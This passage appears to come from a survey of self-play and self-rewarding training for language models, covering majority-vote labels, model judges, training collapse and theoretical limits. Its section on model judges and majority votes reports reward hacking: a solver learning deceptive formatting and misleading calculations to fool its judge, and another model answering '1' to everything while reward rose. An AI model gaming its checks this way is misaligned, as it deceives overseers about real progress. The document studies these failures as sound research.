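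*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) builds on R-Zero's code but restores a few human examples. It alternates five training steps for the generator with ten for the solver. The solver's training score drops sharply each time new questions arrive, because they are harder. The solver can therefore improve while its training score stays flat, so measuring its improvement requires a fixed test.

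Yu and colleagues' experiment suggests why a few examples could help. When their prompts drew on the whole pool of 175 examples, the Vendi score rose to 29.1, well above the pool's own score. Other ways of using the examples gave less variety. The researchers measured only the questions, so how much this variety would improve solving is unknown.

By 2026, researchers had extended the approach beyond text puzzles. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models that use a search engine, and reports that they match or exceed strong models trained on human-made questions. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models to reason about images. One copy of the model describes a picture and asks a question about it, a second writes code that draws the picture, and a third answers the question. Neither method needs a set of training questions, but *Dr. Zero* gets facts from the search engine, and *MM-Zero* relies on drawing software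 to turn code into images.

### Optimisation problems with a program as checker

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of that year's strongest results, on the narrower subject of optimisation problems. In these problems, a company might need to choose quantities that maximise a profit or minimise a cost within certain limits. Programs such as Gurobi can find the best choice once someone has written the problem as equations, but the hard part is turning an ordinary description into the right equations. The paper trained a model to write these equations, using a method called OPT-Zero.

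The generator writes a story, the equations behind it and code that solves them. Gurobi computes the best value from the equations. The solver sees only the story, writes its own equations and code, and earns most of its reward if they lead to the same value. In an early example, a company makes two products:

- Product A earns $5 and uses 2 units of material and 4 hours of labour.
- Product B earns $4 and uses 3 units of material and 2 hours of labour.
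- The company has 120 units of material and 100 hours.

If the company can make fractions of a product, the best plan is 7.5 of A and 35 of B, for a profit of $177.50. If it can make only whole products, the best plan is 8 of A and 34 of B, for $176. It is unclear from the story which is right. During training, OPT-Zero accepts any value within 1% of the reference, so it would accept either profit.

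Gurobi can confirm the best value for a set of equations, but it can't confirm that the equations match the story. OPT-Zero partly addresses this by giving the solver eight attempts at each new problem and discarding the problems it always fails. This would usually remove a story with a missing number, along with some valid problems that are too hard for the solver.

Jiang and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base and ran 15 rounds, giving the solver only 64 practice problems in each. They tested the trained model on 1,492 problems from six benchmarks. The table compares it with the standard Qwen3-8B, GLM-5 (a general model with 744 billion weights) and StepORLM (trained on 50,000 examples that experts and GPT-4o helped prepare).

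| Model | Easy problems (545) | Complex problems (111) | Industrial problems (42) | All 1,492 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8% | 21.6% | 42.9% | 71.5% |
| GLM-5 | 91.4% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 85.9% |
| StepORLM | 97.6% | 77.5% | 52.4% | 90.4% |
| OPT-Zero | 96.7% | 58.6% | 54.8% | 90.3% |

OPT-Zero matches StepORLM overall without any prepared examples, which is impressive, and the run took only about 73 hours on four NVIDIA chips. But OPT-Zero is still far behind on the complex problems, and GLM-5 beats it on both the complex and the industrial ones. OPT-Zero's high total comes mainly from the easier benchmarks, which contain most of the problems.

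Training the generator mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. Without it, the overall score fell from 90.3% to 84.3%. This is probably because the generator has to write correct equations and code for its own stories, which is very close to the skill being tested. Because the two roles share weights, the solver benefits from that practice too.

OPT-Zero rewards its generator based on whether the problem is valid, whether its code is correct, and how it is structured, including the number of variables and constraints and how they overlap. In R-Zero and SPICE, by contrast, the generator's reward depends directly on the solve rate. After each round, OPT-Zero adjusts the target problem size to match problems that the solver gets right 25% to 75% of the time.

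A problem's size is an imperfect guide to its difficulty. In one problem from the last round, a company must choose projects for a hackathon at the lowest cost, with nine categories and ten constraints. Three constraints each require at least one project from a separate group, and the other seven set upper limits. The cheapest projects in the three groups cost 2, 3 and 4 units, so the lowest total is 9. None of the upper limits affects this total, so a solver could ignore all seven and still get full marks for its answer.

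## Training on the model's own marking, and how it breaks down

Gurobi, Lean and Python can mark answers because people have specified exactly what counts as right, but nobody has done this for most tasks. Simonds and colleagues point out in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* that an engineer can check whether a design for an M4 bolt meets the specification, but writing a program to catch every possible fault would take far longer.

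For such tasks, researchers often use the model itself as the checker. Either a copy of the model judges each answer, or the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer counts as correct. Both methods have produced large gains. But because the model produces both the answers and the marks, training can raise the marks without improving the answers.

### A model that judges its own answers

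Simonds and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B as both solver and judge. The judge was a frozen copy that took the question and the solver's final answer, then output "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers hid the rest of the solver's text so that persuasive commentary couldn't affect the verdict.

Simonds and colleagues began with Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. A program can check answers exactly, so the researchers could compare the judge's marks with the truth throughout training. They tried four prompts for the judge, some much more explicit than others. Early in training, the judge got better at rejecting wrong answers under all four. Under three of them, the solver then learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its marks no longer matched its real score. The researchers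 describe tricks such as deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. This did not happen at any point in the run with the most explicit prompt, and the solver gained about 20%, the same as when the program did the marking.

The researchers still relied on the exact program to tell which prompt was safe. Without it, they could have mistaken the rising marks in the other three runs for progress.

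On simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, yet the solver kept improving. *Rate or Fate?* measures a judge by J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Here J was about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, high enough that the errors should slow learning without reversing it. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose slowly during training, although some of the answers counted as wrong were correct but written in notation that the program couldn't read.

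The researchers then had Qwen write variants of integrals using LADDER, attempt them and judge its own answers. Its score on the 2025 MIT Integration Bee exam rose to 43% and then levelled off. That was an 8% improvement over the base model and one point above GPT-4o. The exam has 20 questions, so even if the 8% means percentage points, the gain is fewer than two questions. Simonds and colleagues suspect that the frozen judge limited the score, but they didn't test this by giving the same solver a better judge.

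The researchers also tried GPT-4o as the judge for a stronger solver, the distilled Qwen model from LADDER. The solver's score rose from 50% to 67% and was still rising when they stopped because of the cost. The same solver had reached 73% with LADDER's numerical checker. It was already better at this exam than GPT-4o before training, so a judge can be useful even when it is the weaker problem-solver. GPT-4o was also much harder to trick than the Qwen judge.

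### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a majority vote instead of a judge. Its method is called test-time reinforcement learning, a name Simonds and Yoshiyama had already used for a different method. It trains the model on the test questions themselves, without their answers or any variants. The model generates 64 answers to each question, and half of them go into a GRPO update that rewards agreement with the most common answer among the 64. *TTVS* (2026) later added variants of the test questions but kept the majority vote as the reward.

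Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Mistral-Nemo started with too little knowledge to improve on the AIME, the hardest test, where its accuracy went from 0.8% to 0%.

Much of this improvement was probably sharpening, meaning that the model learned to give its most common answer more often. At the start, 37% of the majority-vote labels on the AIME were correct, so a model that learned only to repeat those majority answers would have scored 37%, close to the final 40.2%.

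Some of the gain also came from making better use of the space allowed for an answer. The untrained 1.5-billion-weight model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, which would be strange if its main weakness was mathematics. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or parts of words), with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. On the hardest problems, where rambling was less likely to be the main obstacle, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

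Training sometimes raised a model's accuracy well above that of its original majority vote. On the AMC, another American mathematics contest, the small model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points higher. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the method taking new votes throughout training, so the labels can improve with the model. In the 2022 experiment with PaLM, training had only brought the accuracy of single answers up to about that of the original vote.

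Zuo and colleagues also explain why wrong labels did so little harm. Although only 37% of the initial AIME labels were correct, 92% of the rewards were. When the model's wrong answers vary widely, most of them don't match the wrong label either, so they correctly get a reward of 0.

This figure makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose 10 of 64 attempts give the same wrong answer, 4 are right, and the other 50 give various other wrong answers. The answer given 10 times becomes the label. The 50 other wrong answers correctly get a reward of 0, so 78% of the rewards are accurate. But training reinforces only the 10 matching wrong answers and makes the 4 right ones less likely.

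### Wrong labels: how a mistaken majority takes over

Suppose a car drives to a town at 40 km/h and returns at 60 km/h, and the question asks for its average speed. The tempting answer is 50, but the car spends longer at the lower speed, so the right answer is 48. A model says 50 in half of its attempts and 48 in 40% of them. Each round of training makes the winning answer 1.5 times as likely relative to all the others. If 50 keeps winning the vote, the answers change as follows:

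| Round | Says 50 (wrong) | Says 48 (right) | Says something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 5 | 88% | 9% | 2% |
| 10 | 98% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

The average reward climbs from 50% to 98% while accuracy falls from 40% to 1.4%. Someone who saw only the votes would conclude that the model had mastered the question. Initially, the correct answer, 48, would win a vote of 32 attempts about a quarter of the time. After one round in favour of 50, that chance drops to about 3%.

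*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a general version of this result, in which training on a majority vote drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the vote discards correct minority answers, which are common on hard problems.

One remedy is to trust only large majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only under strict agreement, and also labels some answers as wrong so that the model can learn to avoid them. This should help early on, but in the example above, the wrong answer would pass an 80% threshold by round 5. TTRL-Guard intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. The survey that describes it, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), cautions that the reward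 still depends on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside evidence by checking the answers with a tool, but this works only where a suitable tool exists.

How long a vote stays useful varies widely. R-Zero's labels became much less accurate within three rounds. In the multiplication experiment by Lee and colleagues, a vote among separately trained models, combined with a length filter, stayed useful for 31 rounds. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reported that the field still lacked a formal framework for when such labels are reliable.

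### Exploited rewards: one answer for every question

When a model is rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers, giving the same answer to every question is simpler than learning mathematics and always earns full marks, because its answers always match.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model that found this solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 32 attempts at each of 16 problems per step and tested it on separate contest problems. When they trained on MATH or old AIME problems, the vote worked about as well as the true answers, and accuracy roughly doubled. But training on MATH for more than two passes led to a collapse.

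The collapse was clearest on DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems. For the first few hundred steps, training on the vote again worked about as well as training on the true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell. By step 1,200, the model answered 1 to every problem. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. The untrained model began a sensible calculation that leads to the correct answer, 8. After training, it wrote "espionage" and then answered 1.

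The training reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run was at its best. At the same moment, the model's outputs moved sharply away from those of the original model, a change researchers can detect without knowing the correct answers to the problems.

Some collapses do less damage. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the model's reasoning stayed largely orderly after a majority-vote collapse, and only the final answer was wrong. Its scores on programming and general knowledge were about the same as before the collapse.

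Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME. The model soon settled on one answer to each question, so every attempt got the same reward and learning stopped. This may be why the small test sets in Zuo and colleagues' experiments caused so little trouble. But majority-vote accuracy after training was only somewhat higher than the original model's.

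They tried three remedies on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** They set aside 1% of the problems, about 170, with true answers. Accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same step as on the other tests, so it showed when to stop. This preserves the gain but doesn't extend it.
- **Fixing the labels in advance.** The original model voted once on every problem, and those labels never changed. The solver could no longer earn a higher reward by changing the labels, and training remained stable. Accuracy was about as good as with new votes at every step, which suggests that updating the labels helped less here than Zuo and colleagues' explanation would imply.
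- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three full passes, or about 1,100 steps. Accuracy came close to that of training on the whole collection with true answers. The researchers could select these problems by the size of the majority alone.

The vote is also more likely to be right on easier problems, so this remedy reduces the number of wrong labels too. But the average reward soon settled at about 0.9, which left the model little to learn. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could still cause a collapse.

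Generators can also exploit their rewards, as with the convoluted "or" statements in Lean. SOAR's reward is harder to exploit because it depends on the student's progress on real problems with known answers.

### Collapse with an accurate checker

Training can also break down when the marks are correct. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on existing programming problems, using a program to test each solution. In one long run, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200.

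Lin's main experiment divided training into ten consecutive campaigns of 20 steps. The basic version used REINFORCE, an older and simpler training rule than GRPO, and started each campaign from the final weights of the one before. In the 7-billion-weight model, the drop began around step 17 on average, and about 78% of it came in a single step. A check at the end of the campaign therefore came too late to prevent it.

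The table shows average accuracy at the end of the tenth campaign.

| Method | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with memory between campaigns | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | not tested | 17.0% |

The memory method, CARE, reviews each campaign after it ends and selects which weights to keep and how to run the next one. It helped the smaller model in four of five paired runs, but the difference for the larger model was well within the noise. Early stopping carries forward the weights from the campaign's best step and limits the next campaign to three steps more than the last one took to reach its peak. This worked much better for the larger model, although the average comes from only three runs.

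GRPO raised the larger model's final score, but accuracy still fell by an average of 16.5 points from the peak to the end of a campaign, compared with 17.6 points for REINFORCE. Combining GRPO with early stopping recovered some of that loss in two of three runs. In the third, accuracy was still above 30% after nine campaigns but fell to zero in the tenth.

Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, lowered accuracy. After three campaigns of 50 steps, accuracy was 22% without a penalty, 8% with a fixed penalty and 0% with a penalty that grew.

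In one of Lin's comparisons, the untrained 7-billion-weight model scored 25.0%, higher than any average in the table. But on another set of Python problems, the same model scored 41.5% after five campaigns of plain REINFORCE, while an untrained 32-billion-weight model scored 34.2%. These results are therefore stronger evidence of unstable training than of how much skill the model gained or lost.

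Lin attributes the collapse to a loss of variety, as training narrows the model to a few patterns that earn reward and overwrites its broader programming skill. This is plausible, but the main experiment tracked only accuracy, not variety. A fall that happens mostly in one step could also come from an unstable weight update.

### Lost variety: answers and problems that repeat

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, directly measured the variety of outputs in Absolute Zero, using Qwen Coder models with 3 and 7 billion weights. Entropy fell in both models during training. The solver's outputs were less varied than the generator's, and freezing the generator slowed the overall decline in the smaller model.

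The trained models did better than their starting models with a few attempts per problem and worse with many, though the loss at many attempts wasn't statistically significant and may not be real. One would expect this pattern from sharpening, but with less loss of variety than Chae and colleagues would expect from ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-play left about 46% of the larger model's weights unchanged, which is less than ordinary reinforcement learning leaves and more than training on worked examples does.

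Chae and colleagues also tried a generator reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. It barely affected entropy and lowered accuracy by 2%. In SPICE, the same kind of reward had done better than Absolute Zero's, so its value seems to depend on the rest of the method. Chae and colleagues suggest rewarding variety directly.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) did this for the practice problems. They first ran R-Zero for longer than its original tests had. The 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model's mathematics average fell from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five, close to its starting score. Meanwhile, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. GPT-4o had instructions to treat questions that shared a core technique as duplicates, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt, so the increase is more informative than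 the exact percentages.

R-Zero's penalty for repetition compared only the wording of questions in the same batch, so it missed questions that were the same problem with different numbers. One was to find the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Others used 5, 7 and 11, or 3, 5 and 7. The answers are 3, 20 and 54, but one method solves them all. A generator can also repeat a question from an earlier round word for word without penalty.

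In R-Diverse, a coding model turns each question into a short Python program that leaves out the story and separates the numbers from the method. Another model measures how similar the programs are. The generator loses reward for writing questions that resemble others in the batch or any stored from past rounds. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's practice.

With these changes, the 4-billion-weight model's average rose in each of the five rounds Li and colleagues ran, from 49.0 after the first to 52.6 after the last. The share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. The 8-billion-weight model reached 56.5, compared with 53.1 for R-Zero after five rounds.

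It is uncertain whether the climb was steady. Between the third and fourth rounds, the smaller model's score on the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 questions, rose from 6.3% to 16.0%. That added 1.4 points to the seven-test average, more than the average's whole gain for that round. Chance swings of this size are too small to explain the gap of almost ten points between R-Diverse and R-Zero after five rounds.

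R-Diverse still takes its labels from a majority vote, so wrong labels alone probably don't explain R-Zero's decline. But wrong labels and repetitive questions may be connected, because a solver that practises the same few kinds of question will repeat the same mistakes in its votes.

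## What the cases share and what limits their gains

All the experiments train a solver on practice problems. They differ in where the problems come from, what, if anything, checks the answers, and how much outside help the model gets. The first table compares what went into each experiment.

| Case | Target problems | Generator | Checker | Main outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER (small model) | Integrals it couldn't solve | The untrained model | Numerical check | Integrals from university courses and GPT-4o |
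| Addition, units first | Sums of up to 100 digits | A simple program | None | 2 million correct sums |
| AlphaProof | One competition problem at a time | Gemini | Lean | Gemini's variants; human proofs |
| SOAR | Problems failed 128 times | A trained copy | The copy's own answers | True answers to the hard problems |
| SGS | 3,323 theorems | A trained copy | Lean | Scoring rules for the guide |
| Absolute Zero | None | The solver itself | Python | Three kinds of task |
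| R-Zero | None | A trained copy | Majority vote | A prompt listing competition topics |
| Self-Questioning | None | The solver itself | Majority vote, or tests it wrote | Prompts revised by hand |
| Majority vote on DAPO | 17,398 contest problems | None | Majority vote | The problems |

The second table compares the results.

| Case | Gain | Tested on unseen problems? | Where progress stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
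| LADDER (small model) | 1% to 82% | Yes | Level after about 250 steps |
| Addition, units first | 16 to 100 digits | Yes | No limit found |
| AlphaProof | 43.7% to 58.3% of past IMO problems, using far more computing | No, it practised for the test problems | Still rising at the largest budget |
| SOAR | 18.9% of hard MATH problems in 32 tries, against 9.6% for direct training | Yes | Runs ended after 200 rounds |
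| SGS | Estimated ceiling about 7% above the best baseline's | No | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% |
| Absolute Zero | 27.5 to 38.4 in mathematics (plain 7-billion-weight model) | Yes | Rose, then fell in a later 15-round test |
| R-Zero | 42.6 to 49.1 in mathematics | Yes | Peaked in round 3 |
| Self-Questioning | 79.1% to 94.8% in multiplication | Yes | Runs ended after 100 steps |
| Majority vote on DAPO | About three-quarters of the level reached with true answers | Yes | Peaked after 400–600 steps, then collapsed |

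*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the later test of Absolute Zero, ran it and five other training loops for 15 rounds each. Performance rose, levelled off and then declined in all six, including R-Diverse, which had still been improving when its original test ended after five rounds.

### How the generator learns about its targets

In LADDER, AlphaProof and SGS, the generator reads the target problem. In SOAR, the teacher never sees the targets, but its reward depends on how well the student does on them. The generators in Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Self-Questioning have no targets at all. For addition, the researchers decided that the next problems should be one digit longer, so the program that wrote them needed no training.

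Showing the generator a target problem takes little compute and lets it write practice for that specific problem. But related problems aren't necessarily useful, as when LADDER accidentally produced hard integrals. SOAR measures usefulness directly, which requires training 16 students in every round.

Linking the practice problems to the target seems to matter most when the aim is to solve particular problems. SGS needed such a link to make better progress on its fixed list of theorems, while Absolute Zero and R-Zero improved on broad benchmarks without one.

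### Sharpening: making good answers more likely

A model that already produces good answers some of the time can improve without learning anything new. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) developed a mathematical theory of this idea, which they call sharpening, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Sharpening is any process that shifts the model towards answers with a high self-reward, a score that the model can compute for any answer without outside help. It improves accuracy only if those answers also tend to be right.

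The simplest self-reward is the probability that the model assigns to its whole answer. A model can need training to give its own most likely answer because it writes one word at a time, and the most likely first word may not begin the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, four endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 15%. After B, one ending follows 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. If the model picks the most likely word at each step, it starts with A and misses the most likely answer.

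Huang and colleagues show that finding a model's most likely answer is extremely hard in the worst case, even though the probability of any given answer is easy to compute. One remedy is to sample many answers, keep the most likely one and train the model to give it directly. Once that answer has a probability above one half, choosing the most likely word at each step will always find it.

The cost depends on how often the starting model produces its best answer. The theory measures this with a coverage coefficient:

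C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y* | x)

Here π(y* | x) is the probability that the starting model gives its most likely answer, y*, to prompt x. If that probability is 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the rest, C is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, and almost all of C comes from the second group. A prompt in that group needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of producing y* at least once.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for methods that sample only from the starting model, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to C in the worst case. A curriculum can get around this bound because, after practice on easier problems, the samples come from the improved model, which may give the right answer far more often. Huang and colleagues also show that deliberate exploration can get around the bound under additional assumptions.

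In experiments with seven models and six tasks, picking the most likely of 50 answers was often more accurate than choosing the most likely word at each step. Training could then build some of that improvement into the model.

Sharpening also cannot raise a model's accuracy above that of its highest-scoring answers. If those answers are right on 60% of questions, perfect sharpening gives 60% accuracy. The early PaLM experiment looks like a clear case of this limit, since training raised single-answer accuracy almost exactly to that of the original majority vote.

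### The gap between generating and checking

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain from its own judgement before any training takes place. They have it answer each question many times, judge the answers and discard those it rejects. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all of them:

gap = J(filtered answers) − J(all answers)

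If training copies the filtered answers with an error of at most ε, one round improves average accuracy, J, by at least gap − ε.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 36 right ones and 18 wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 36/54, or 67%, are right, so the gap between their accuracy and the model's original 40% is 27 percentage points.

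Another round of filtering removes more wrong answers if the judge's errors are independent each time. But a judge that always accepts the same wrong answers will accept everything the newly trained model writes, so the gap will be zero. The table assumes that training copies the accepted answers perfectly.

| Round | Judge makes fresh errors | Judge repeats its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% |
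| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 86% | 67% |
| 3 | 95% | 67% |

Real models seem closer to the right-hand column. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained four models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, on grade-school word problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it lasted no longer in the larger models. When the 7-billion-weight model judged answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", without writing out its reasoning, the gap nearly vanished after one round.

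Checking also isn't always easier than answering, and the gap depends on the model as well as the task. On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model tested, presumably because a model that can't recall a fact can't recognise it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, the gap was much larger for the largest models. Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights solved 8.8% of them and had a gap of 17 points. Smaller versions had almost no gap, even though checking a finished Sudoku takes only a few simple rules.

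An exact checker such as Lean never accepts a wrong proof. If a model proves a theorem in 2% of its attempts, all the accepted proofs are right, so the gap between their accuracy and the model's is 98 points. A gap remains until the model can prove the theorem reliably. But if the model never proves it, there are no proofs to keep, and the gains are limited by the supply of problems the model can sometimes solve rather than by the checker.

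### How the gap closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with two equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, which is low when the model gives its answers a high probability. S is the uncertainty of an ordinary answer, and V is that of the best answer the model can select from several of its own. In a simplified form,

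dS/dt = −αk(S − V)
dV/dt = −βk(S − V)

The gap S − V drives both improvements. The constants α and β set how fast the solver and the checker improve, k sets the overall speed, and t counts rounds. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(S − V)/dt = −k(α − β)(S − V),

so the gap shrinks exponentially. The solver's total improvement is the starting gap multiplied by α/(α − β).

For example, let S start at 1.0 and V at 0.7, with α = 3, β = 1 and k = 0.1. The gap halves about every 3.5 rounds, and the solver's total improvement is 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.45, so both values end at 0.55. If the checker didn't improve, S would fall only to 0.7.

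The total improvement therefore depends heavily on the ratio of β to α. If the checker improves 90% as fast as the solver, the total improvement is ten times the starting gap. If the two improve equally fast, the gap never closes and the equations set no limit on improvement. Sun and colleagues assume that the solver improves faster, so their model describes a plateau but doesn't prove that one must occur.

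The curves fit the measured uncertainty of one small model, Phi-4-mini, well over ten rounds. But low uncertainty doesn't imply high accuracy, since the model that learned to answer 1 to every question had almost no uncertainty left.

Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. For Llama 3.2 3B, this raised accuracy on the MATH training problems from 49.2% to an average of 52.5%. On GSM8K, where Llama alone had already reached 88.7%, using DeepSeek-V3's answers lowered accuracy slightly. Whether these answers were added in the first round, in the eighth, or a few at a time made little difference.

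### Can a closed loop create information?

If a model learns only from its own outputs, it is hard to see where new knowledge could come from. Wang and colleagues state this objection precisely. Let X be the ability the model is trying to acquire, P the model's weights before a round and P′ the weights after it. The mutual information I(P; X) measures how much the weights reveal about X. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

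I(P′; X) ≤ I(P; X).

A model that trains on its own sampled answers can keep or lose information about X, but can't gain any. The proof assumes that nothing in the loop depends on X except through the current weights. This allows random sampling but rules out true answers, outside documents and informative marks from an independent checker.

Most of the successful experiments don't meet this condition. Yang and colleagues distinguish training data that a model finds in existing sources, obtains by acting in an environment, or generates entirely by itself. The inequality applies in full only when the model generates the data entirely by itself and also marks its own answers. LADDER's numerical check, Lean and the Python interpreter all add information from outside the model.

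A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a verdict carries 0.08 bits on average, and if it never succeeds, the verdict carries none. This is another reason to practise on problems of medium difficulty.

A second reply, which applies even without a checker, is that mutual information ignores how much computation is needed to use the information. The rules of multiplication determine the product of any two seven-digit numbers, so someone who knows the rules has all the information needed to find it, but may still get it wrong. Huang and colleagues make this point about language models, arguing that self-improvement extracts "hidden knowledge" and is a computational phenomenon, not a statistical one.

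Addition is the clearest experimental example. The random practice sums contained no information about how to add, and nothing checked the answers, yet the model progressed from 16 digits to 100. The inequality still holds, because the rule for addition was already in the weights and the model only became more reliable at applying it.

The objection is correct, but it rules out less than it appears to. It applies most strongly to facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the date of an obscure battle, and the trivia results fit this. It is much weaker in mathematics, where the answers follow from a few rules. The computational reply holds only if the model contains the necessary rules in some form, produces or recognises good answers often enough to learn from them, and avoids reinforcing too many mistakes.

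### New ability or better odds?

The sharpening account raises the question of whether reinforcement learning ever takes a model beyond what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training by giving both many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, an untrained model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

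The pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain it. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

As one model trained, its accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell. Six versions of reinforcement learning gave similar results. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, improved results at every number of attempts.

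From this, Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the untrained one. Some of the evidence is thin, because they measured how likely the untrained model was to write the trained model's solutions on only two contest problems. "Already present" also has no clear boundary, since a language model gives almost any text some probability, however small.

Training that makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do can also let it solve long problems that it could not previously solve in any practical number of attempts. If a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will complete the proof 36% of the time.

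The tests also used ordinary training on existing problems, without easier variants of those the model failed. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, from June 2026, takes the opposing view that curriculum training can extend a model's reasoning beyond the base model's capacity.

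Later results are mixed. Yang (2026) found a crossover in all four controlled runs but in only one of nine public models. In *AuXSpec*, *GASP* and SOAR, training helped models solve some problems that they had failed to solve in 100 or more attempts.

The long SGS run also proved theorems that its baseline did not prove, but that doesn't settle the question, because nobody gave the untrained prover millions of attempts at the same theorems.

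The results suggest that training usually makes a model more likely to solve problems it can already sometimes solve, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training can also widen that range, most plausibly when the practice includes problems just beyond what the model can reliably solve. None of these tests shows a model acquiring an idea that had no trace in its earlier behaviour, and it is hard to think of a test that could.

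### Why several loops stop after about three rounds

Some self-play methods have a built-in ceiling. In SPIN, a model learns to prefer an expert's answers to its own earlier ones. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a form of imitation. The distance between the model and the expert can be measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure. Under ideal training, each round shrinks it to at most 1 − 1/β of its previous value, where β, which must be at least 1, controls how cautiously the model changes. With β = 2, at most half the divergence remains after one round and at most one-eighth after three.

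The model stops improving when it matches the expert, because its answers and the expert's are then indistinguishable. A similar proof shows that a model learning from a fixed judge's preferences approaches whatever the judge ranks highest.

Li and colleagues ran their own variant of SPIN for six rounds and found that the average score of a 4-billion-weight model levelled off after the third. This agrees with the theory only in a general way. The experiment used a different training rule from the one in the proof, with β set to 0.001, so the theory doesn't predict that the score would level off after three rounds. Because the practice prompts and expert answers came from an existing dataset, the result is most relevant to loops with a fixed set of answers or a fixed judge, and less relevant to models that write new problems.

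Wang and colleagues studied loops of the latter kind by measuring how much each round's practice material differs from the last. They train a small language model on the problems and answers from one round, then test how well it predicts those from the next. Their "learnable information gain" is

C_t = L(round t) − L(round t − 1),

where L is the small model's average prediction error per word or part of a word. In the ideal case, this equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy, or variety.

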